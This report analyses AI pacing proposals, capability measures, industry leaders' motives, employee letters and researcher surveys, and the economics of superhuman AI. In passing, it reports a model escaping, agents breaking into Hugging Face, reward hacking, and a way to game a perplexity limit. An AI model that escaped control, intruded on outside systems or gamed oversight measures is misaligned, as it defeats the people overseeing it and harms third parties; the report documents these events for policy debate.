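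Pachocki had already conceded part of this when he listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure and proposed using it alongside others. Kaplan's figures are decisive against a limit on loss alone but much weaker against the combination Pachocki suggested. They still show that such a combination would have to rely heavily on the other measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, hardly differ on Pachocki's measure.

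A limit would also change how developers train their models. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score rather than the intended goal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a way to evade a limit. A company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would give it infinite perplexity, so it would appear very weak by that measure. Auditors would catch that, but they might miss subtler versions, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

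Companies would also need to use the same test. Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity scores are comparable only when models are tested on the same data, split into tokens the same way. Larsen and his colleagues think a reasonable third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared dataset. That seems right, and the problem is smaller than the missing half of training.

The measures differ even on how fast AI is improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at that point. As a possible explanation, three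 METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of reasoning, and that using them better raises test scores without lowering loss.

### How much AI research AI already does

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The 26% is the better indicator of self-improvement, because an AI can write most of a project's code while a person decides what the project is for and whether it worked.

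OpenAI measures how often its agents finish real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, from 13% to 35%. People still have to check the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

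METR's tests show more dramatic progress. They measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach 160 hours, or a working month, in about nine months.

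At a similar success rate, OpenAI's agents manage about three hours of real research, while public models manage up to 27 hours of METR's tasks. Part of the gap may come from which humans were timed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of forecasts based on METR's tests, reports that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison. It also finds that at a stricter standard of 80% success, AI manages tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that the OpenAI figure is growing much more slowly than those forecasts imply. This is good evidence against treating the 27 hours as a measure of ordinary office work. But an agent that succeeds half the time is already useful to a researcher who can run it again or discard the failures.

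The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At METR's rate of doubling, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

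It is less clear whether progress has sped up because of AI's help. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted parts of METR's work, including its analysis of bottlenecks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off speed-up that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, long before agents could have caused it.

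If nostalgebraist is right, progress could speed up once and then stay at its new speed. That would give people more time than a self-reinforcing process would, but no more than they have at the present pace.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. They believe AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside human staff by March 2028. They also say that fully automating everything would be dangerous, and want an international body that could slow development when necessary. Others expect faster change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half, and says the AI Futures Project thinks it more likely.

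### Why continuing is the default

Legislatures and international negotiators usually need years to reach major agreements. At METR's rate, the time horizon would double between six and seven times in two years, making the longest tasks models could complete about a hundred times as long. By the time a law written for today's models took effect, developers would have very different ones.

Even specialists find it hard to predict how fast AI will progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought this much too low, because a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours, from a harder set of tasks, was close to her original guess. A government that consulted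 her in both January and March would have received two quite different estimates of how much time it had.

AI development can pass human level without anyone deciding that it should, because a company trains its next model much as it trained the last one, and its agents keep working while managers and officials debate. To stop, particular people would have to decide to do so on disputed evidence. Stopping would also take away tools that researchers value. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

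Companies can act quickly when they choose to. OpenAI halted the training of its strongest models in September after one of them escaped. But an escape alerts a company in a way that a model matching people at one more kind of work does not. Outsiders may learn of such a gain months later, since METR's time horizons cover public models and not the stronger internal ones. Amodei's proposed waiting period would help by giving people time to examine each new model.

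The less time there is to decide, the more likely AI is to pass human level before anyone has decided whether it should. This makes it more likely that developers will continue, even if many of them would have preferred to stop.

### Arbitrary lines that people can enforce

A limit on AI could still be enforceable even if it marked no natural boundary. A car going 70 miles an hour is hardly different from one going 69, but a speed limit of 70 works because drivers know the number in advance, can read their speed, and may be fined if the police catch them exceeding it. Altman and Pachocki themselves compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies had added seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests. Governments could likewise choose a numerical limit for AI without settling what human intelligence is.

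The US government has already set a threshold based on training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a rule that President Trump later revoked. Compute is useful as a threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts. But as developers find more efficient methods, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, so a limit at that figure would have missed many of the systems it was meant to catch.

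A workable threshold would therefore have to depend on ability as well as effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an approach in which developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. To test whether a model helps with biological weapons, for instance, they can give novices a simulated series of steps and compare how many succeed with and without the model. This approach avoids the question of human level, but developers can run the test only once the model exists.

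The comparison with speed limits fails here because a speeding driver can slow down, whereas a company that trains too capable a model still has it afterwards, and somebody may steal it. The limit therefore needs to be well below the level of capability that is dangerous. If measured time horizons can be wrong by a factor of 2.3, a government that wanted no model to exceed 100 hours would have to set its limit at about 43 hours.

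Someone other than the company would also have to do the measuring, and it would have to include models the company never releases. Kaplan proposes combining an ability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. This is harder to game than any one number, but it leaves more to argue about when the results conflict, and someone would need the authority to settle those arguments. Larsen and his colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and note that Pachocki didn't name a third party.

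They also point out that under a limit on models, companies would keep finding better training methods without using them. If the limit were lifted or somebody broke it, AI could quickly become as capable as it would have been without the limit. One remedy is to limit the research as well. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what every chip is doing, so that auditors can check how much of their computing power goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

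Any threshold developers adopted now would permit abilities that are already superhuman, such as those in mathematics, and might forbid some that are still below human level. It could halt AI's progress but could not keep AI at human level in every ability.

Choosing a number is also becoming urgent. Pachocki has set neither a first limit nor a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured, a developer at 0.76 would take about five months to enter the range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, it would have taken almost three years.

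## What the people who build AI say they want

If AI will pass human level unless particular people decide to stop it, what those people want matters. The heads of the leading companies have described their aims in essays, interviews and at least one private email. Thousands of researchers have answered surveys, and more than a thousand employees signed a public letter in 2026. They give several reasons for building superhuman AI, and many also say it might kill everyone.

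### Cures and abundance

OpenAI gave its reasons for building superintelligence most directly in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They gave two reasons to build it despite the dangers. The first was that it would lead to a much better world, with astonishing economic growth and help with problems that people cannot solve alone. The second was that stopping its development would be difficult and "unintuitively risky", because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year and the number of groups building it keeps rising. They thought a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

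Only the first of these is a motive. The second is a forecast about other people, much like Vinge's, and someone could believe it while wishing nobody would build superintelligence. It is also in tension with the founders' own proposals. They wanted an international agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects, and thought that tracking computing power and energy use could help a great deal with this. An agency able to do that could probably also enforce a limit on capability. They also suggested capping how much the most capable AI could improve each year, three years before Altman endorsed pacing.

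Altman's later essays are more exuberant. In January 2025, he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He expected superintelligent tools to speed up science far beyond what people could manage and massively increase prosperity. "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future," he wrote. A month earlier, according to TIME, he had predicted that AGI would matter less than most people think and that a "long continuation" would lead from there to superintelligence.

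Altman still treats human-level AI as a point on the way to superintelligence. In June 2025 he called OpenAI "before anything else" a superintelligence research company, as quoted in fasterplease's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. In *Ten years*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, he wrote that the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within another decade.

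Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts more weight on medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined AI more intelligent than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, and suggested it might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

This hope may not require AI beyond human level. A million copies of an AI no better than a competent human researcher, working day and night, might also cure many diseases, and nobody knows how much of the progress Amodei describes depends on greater intelligence and how much on more labour. But as long as some disease remained incurable, developers would have a reason to build a more capable system.

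Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, sees a contradiction in such hopes. She told TIME, in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, that some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to find solutions nobody has thought of but not to escape the controls people put on it. This is a good objection to their optimism, but weaker evidence about what they will do, since people often act on contradictory hopes.

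### The pull of discovery

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, used to paraphrase this remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He had stopped quoting Oppenheimer by 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

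Hinton's admission is more credible than most statements of motive because it doesn't make him look good and didn't raise any money. Curiosity can also motivate researchers who have no customers or rivals, and a curious researcher will probably find a machine cleverer than any person more interesting than one that only equals us.

Others describe something similar. In *Reflections*, Altman says he has the job he had dreamed of since he was a little kid, and recalls that OpenAI's founders were excited to try to make their mark on history. In the same month, Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he rather missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence", as Windows Central reported. He was probably half joking, but the remark suggests that he enjoyed the research as a puzzle.

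Helping humanity and understanding intelligence were also the most common stated goals among the 72 active projects to build AGI that McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum counted in 2020 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. The count is a poor guide to today's race, because most of those projects were small and a few rich companies now matter far more than the rest. A project can also say that it wants to benefit humanity whether or not it does.

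### Being first, or keeping others from being first

Executives say in public that someone is going to build the technology and that it had better be them, but they seldom say that they simply want to win.

Altman made this argument privately in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in an email to Elon Musk that later came out in a lawsuit between them. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Earlier that year he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TIME. He was trying to win Musk's support, but the email shows that he held the view before he had a product to sell or a regulator to worry about.

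Anyone who distrusts the current leader can make the same argument, so it tends to create more developers. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, started xAI in 2023. In February 2025, while building AI himself, Musk put the chance that it would annihilate humanity at 20% and predicted AI "smarter than all humans combined" by about 2029 or 2030.

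Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2026 that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. His argument treats the risk of concentrated control as a reason to build superintelligence.

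Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who promised "humanist" superintelligence that would serve people and stay within limits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in September 2026 that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays under human control, as quoted in Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than anything the other companies have said about their motives, but Microsoft would be the one judging whether its AI was under control.

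### Machines as successors, and the row over a "handover"

A few researchers would welcome AI that takes over from people. The best known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", he argued that machines will take over humanity's leading role and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. For someone with this view, the purpose of building AI is to go past human level.

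Sutton does not run a frontier developer, and none of the leading companies says succession is its aim. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google co-founder Larry Page argued in a conversation that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in evolution, but Google has never adopted such a goal.

A milder version of the idea caused a public quarrel in November 2026. On the 25th, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei had come to agree that people will, and should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, which summarises the report, adds that Anthropic disputed it. A spokesperson said Amodei had consistently argued for human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

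Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He would reject autocracy even if it made better decisions than democracy, which he doubts, and he wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his further complaint that people confuse AI running the world with AI doing a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

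The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* set two of his earlier remarks beside this denial. In February he had said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits his distinction, since a surgeon or a pilot does not govern anyone. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would give orders to people and to other AIs. That is harder to reconcile with the distinction, though he may have been predicting this without wanting it. His denial also doesn't settle what some of his employees believe, which was the subject of the original report. The evidence about their beliefs comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic's rivals had reason to encourage the story because they privately worried that talk of ceding control would provoke politicians.

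Three days earlier, on 22 November, one of those rivals, Alexandr Wang, had posted an essay on X saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang founded the data company Scale AI and joined Meta in June 2025 to lead its superintelligence division. He said it was lazy thinking for people in the industry to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is to make it safe. "What I *am* saying is this path is not inevitable," he added the next day, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

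This contradicts the second reason OpenAI gave in 2023, and Wang's own job is to build superintelligence. But he did not propose abandoning that goal. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as expecting AI to vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. He thinks the remaining gaps are specialised know-how, experiments and "plumbing". He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over self-improvement without limits, or over an AI a thousand times as capable as they are. He did not name a level at which Meta would stop. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he also did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave.

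Wang did write that Zuckerberg had called on all the companies, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers and not for recursive self-improvement. This would matter if they did it, because they would have less computing power for building the next generation of models. The proposal also suits Meta, which reaches billions of people through its apps.

Altman took the same side. Earlier in November he had said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control" is "a terrible sales pitch". The executives disagreed about who should make decisions once superhuman AI exists, but those on both sides expect to build it. A company can therefore reject handing decisions over to AI and still build AI that goes far past human level.

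### The employees' letter

The open letter that first made "pacing" a common word in the industry came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The version stored on the campaign's site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

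The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is why so many people could sign. Someone who was unsure whether it was time to slow down, or who did not expect AI to kill everyone, could still want a working way to slow AI development.

Company leaders signed the letter alongside staff. They included Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

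Some signatories added comments, which range widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped that the new tools of government would not become excessive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes that the signatories do not agree with one another.

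Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, wrote that by default it is in the interest of each company and country "to push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off if the future arrived more gradually. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes his comment. If most signatories think this way, their reluctance will have little effect until somebody changes those interests.

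Many people signed the letter, but the count doesn't show what share of AI developers agree with it. The companies include Google, Meta and Microsoft, where most employees have nothing to do with training AI models, and people who liked the letter were the most likely to sign it. The signers' seniority is more informative, because it shows that many of the people who direct the research want the option of slowing down together.

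Altman's own remarks that week combined enthusiasm with caution. According to Fortune (2026), he said of superintelligence, "I think it's going to be incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", and said he was excited to get to work on it. In a podcast interview released the day the letter came out, he said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

### A resignation and the replies to it

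Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

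Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he owned any of its shares. He therefore had no shares that would gain value if he made the company's technology sound powerful, the motive people usually suspect behind such warnings. By June 2025, at least ten people had already left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology's power, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

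Two of his former colleagues, both still at Anthropic, confirmed much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

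Marks was giving an impression, which may be skewed because he works among people who study the dangers. If he is right, the companies' leaders have noticed the danger and are pressing on anyway. That would also complicate Katja Grace's worry that the most alarmed people leave and the less alarmed make the decisions, since some of the most alarmed have stayed and risen, and their companies have kept building.

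In private, many staff agreed with Coxon. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The article drew on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, six of whom said that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. That is a stronger demand than the one in the July letter. Nobody knows how many employees want such a pause, and those who are happy with their company's direction have less reason to talk to a reporter.

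### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reach people who would not sign a letter or speak to a journalist. Three recent surveys are relevant, though their questions and respondents differ.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at six leading publication venues | About 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress |
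| AAAI | 2024–25 | 475 people, 67% in universities and 19% in companies | 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, 15.7% to pause it temporarily and 25.5% to keep the current pace |

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Their answers split almost evenly, with slightly more favoring faster progress. This was the third round of the survey, after 2016 and 2022, and by far the largest. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from about 2060 to 2047. So most of those answering the 2023 question about speed still thought such machines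 were more than twenty years away.

AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Teun van der Weij, summarising its survey, took the 77% as a sign that researchers do not agree that AGI should be the main goal. That seems fair, but choosing this answer does not mean opposing AGI, since a person can put safety first and still want AGI, or even superintelligence, to be built.

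The news site Cybernews carried out the most recent survey, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives its results in detail. The percentages correspond to about 40 people who wanted to slow down, 16 who wanted a pause and 26 who wanted no change. The first two groups together make up 55%, but even a random sample this small could be off by nearly ten points either way. The researchers answered a month after Coxon's resignation, when AI's dangers were constantly in the news. Only 21% came from North America, where most of the frontier developers are.

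Almost half of the same sample expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. More respondents named human misuse as the greatest risk of the next ten years (38%) than AI systems with the wrong goals (20%). Someone who mainly fears misuse may want better safeguards and slower releases without minding how capable AI becomes.

Together, the surveys suggest that support for slowing down has grown since 2023, which would make sense after the events of 2026, but the samples are too different to measure the increase. The surveys provide even less evidence about stopping at human level, because none of these questions covered it. The respondents were also mostly academics, who have no say in when a company trains its next model.

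### Whether reluctant staff can hold a company back

A chief executive who describes a glorious future is also speaking to investors and recruits, and one who warns of disaster may have regulators in mind. We can partly correct for this by looking for what they say consistently to different audiences. Altman has predicted or promised AI beyond human level in a private email, public essays and interviews, over eleven years in which OpenAI grew from an idea into one of the world's most valuable companies, so he very likely means it. His warnings go back even further and are probably sincere too, but for most of those years they didn't keep him from going ahead.

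Employees have more power than their job titles suggest, because a company that trains AI models depends on a few hundred people who are very hard to replace. This was clearest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The staff had overruled the board, which was legally in charge, and restored the leader who wanted to build superintelligence. They did so partly because many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart.

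In 2018, Google's employees used similar power to end the company's work on Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against it, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

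The events of September 2026 are harder to interpret. Coxon posted on a Tuesday, Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, and Amodei published his call for pacing that Saturday. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei shortly afterwards and, citing safety, postponed OpenAI's public share sale until 2027.

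The timing suggests that pressure from staff had some effect, but the chief executives were already moving in this direction. Amodei had signed the July letter, and by the end of that month Altman had said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Two days before Coxon's posts, Pachocki had written that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon probably affected when the executives spoke more than what they said. They offered pacing, less than the pause some of their employees wanted.

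Executives who sympathise with their staff still have reasons to refuse them. The Irish Times lists planned share offerings, competition from Chinese start-ups, and fear that an agreement among companies to pause would break competition law. Individual researchers face a similar problem, since anyone who quits over safety loses all influence over the company and a colleague takes over the work.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* outlines a pledge, so far only a proposal, under which researchers at different companies would promise to pause their work if certain conditions were met. If the main condition were that enough others had promised too, nobody would have to stop alone. The pledge would not require a law or an agreement between companies, but a large share of the people who train models would have to sign it, including some in China.

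The threat of a staff walkout will probably weaken over time. Anthropic said when it went public that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. People still lead most of the company's research, so a walkout today would halt much of it. A walkout would do much less damage to a company whose models could develop their own successors.

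## Whether profit requires AI beyond human level

Executives and researchers may want to build superhuman AI, but they need funding to pay for the chips. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" that makes restraint very hard, as Quartz reported. That money discourages developers from stopping at human level only if much of it can't be earned without going further. If a developer could earn as much from AI that only matched people, it could stop there without disappointing its investors.

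### Why equal products earn little

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the main prize for AI companies is AGI that could replace workers one for one, because even a fraction of the world's wages would bring them trillions of dollars a year. He thinks the companies believe that a worker won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that an employer would pay that much to replace the worker. AI short of AGI can make workers more productive, but in his view only AGI can fully take their place.

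This is a reason to reach human level, not to pass it. An AI that does an accountant's work as well as the accountant can take over the job without being better. Competition between sellers is the financial reason to go further.

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a buyer, and running an AI to do it costs $5. A single seller could charge almost $100 if the buyer had no cheaper way to get the work done. If two sellers offer equally good AI, the one that charges more loses the sale, so they undercut each other until the price is about $5. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The buyer keeps nearly all the value, and neither seller earns anything towards the cost of training its model.

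Now suppose one seller improves its AI, so that its result is worth $130 to the buyer. The buyer can still get the ordinary result for $5 and come out $95 ahead. At a price of $35, the better result also leaves the buyer $95 ahead, so $35 is the most that the better seller can charge:

highest price = rival's price + extra value of the better result = 5 + (130 − 100) = 35

If the improved AI still costs $5 per task to run, its owner makes a profit of up to $30 per task until the rival catches up. The price then falls back to $5, and the leader has to improve again. If the better model cost $3 billion to train and its lead lasted six months, its owner would have to sell 100 million tasks at the full $30 profit in that time to recover the money.

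This calculation doesn't depend on how well people do the work. Each seller needs to be better than the other sellers, so it has the same reason to improve its AI whether that AI is below or above human level. The incentive ends only where buyers stop gaining from better work. If the ordinary result is already as good as the buyer can use, the improved AI's result is also worth $100, so its owner can charge no more than $5 and earns no premium. Whether profit pushes developers past human level therefore depends mainly on how much more buyers would pay for work that no person could do.

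A seller could also compete by cutting costs, which wouldn't require more capable AI. But in this example, even a seller whose AI cost nothing to run would earn only $5 per task against a rival charging $5, a sixth of what a seller would earn from the better result.

### What better-than-human work is worth

Some work, such as a tax return or a transcript, can't be better than correct. Once AI does such work as well as a careful professional, buyers gain only from fewer mistakes, though that can still be worth paying for. If a firm pays someone $10 to check each task, an AI so reliable that nobody needs to check it is worth $10 more per task, but there is little left to improve after that.

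In other work, greater skill would remain valuable well past the human level. A drug company with a thousand human-level AI chemists may still fail to find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and a better chemist might find one worth billions of dollars. Chip design and the search for new materials are similar.

Buyers also compete with one another. A trading firm, a party to a lawsuit or a company defending its network needs to do better than its opponent. If both sides have human-level AI, either one gains by buying something stronger and the other then has to do the same, so this demand doesn't stop at any particular level of ability.

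Work with a natural limit may well account for most of the world's wages, but even a small remainder could be valuable. If superhuman AI added 1% to a $100 trillion economy, that would be $1 trillion a year, though developers would capture only part of it.

Developers are eager users of better AI because it speeds up their own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that without this, it will lose to its rivals. If so, Anthropic would have a use for superhuman AI before any customer asked for it. But an AI that builds better AI pays for itself only if someone eventually buys the results, or if investors keep believing that someone will.

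### Tools, services and normal technology

Several writers doubt that the economy needs AI beyond human level. Aguirre questions whether new medicines and materials require AGI, and under his plan developers would make their money from Tool AI. This would be a large business, but toolmakers compete too, and any of them could gain by making its tool a little more autonomous or general than its rivals' tools. Aguirre's own account of what developers stand to gain explains why they would be tempted, and why he wants a legal limit instead of relying on the market.

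The engineer Eric Drexler proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating, designing a circuit or writing a program. Some would help develop new services. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do everything people wanted from a superintelligence, including AI research, without anyone building a single general agent with its own goals. If Drexler is right, buyers don't need such an agent. But his proposal doesn't limit the services to human level, and each could be far better than any person at its task. His argument concerns the form superhuman AI will take, so it gives little reason to expect developers to stop at human level.

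The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to saying that more capable AI will not be profitable. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. They argue that a new method affects the economy only after companies build products with it and people and firms decide to use those products. They expect the whole process to take decades.

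In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe much office work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. They argue that AI shrinks the middle layer, but that more capable models alone will not automate the other two. They apply this idea to programming, where AI is most advanced and few regulations stand in the way.

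Suppose people on a software project spend three weeks deciding what to build, five writing the code and two getting the customer to use it. An AI that wrote the code instantly would shorten the project from ten weeks to five. A model a thousand times better at coding could not shorten it further, so the customer would have no reason to pay more for that model.

In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, only 37% of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries reported that AI was adding to their companies' operating profit, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. The other companies may gain more from reorganising their work around the AI they already have than from buying a better model.

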